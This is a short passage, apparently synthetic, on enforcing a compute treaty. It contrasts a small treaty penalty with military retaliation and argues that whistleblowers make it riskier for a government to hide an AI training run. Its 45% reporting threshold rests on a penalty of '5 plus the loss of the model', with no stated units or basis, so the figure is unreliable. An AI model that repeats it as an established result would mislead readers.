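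Gallucci was considering military retaliation, whereas a compute treaty can set a penalty small enough that a government would still report and accept it. Whistleblowers would also make silence riskier, because a government can conceal a run only if every official who learns of it keeps quiet. If the penalty for a late report is 5 plus the loss of the model, a government does better to report once it believes the chance of exposure is above about 45%.
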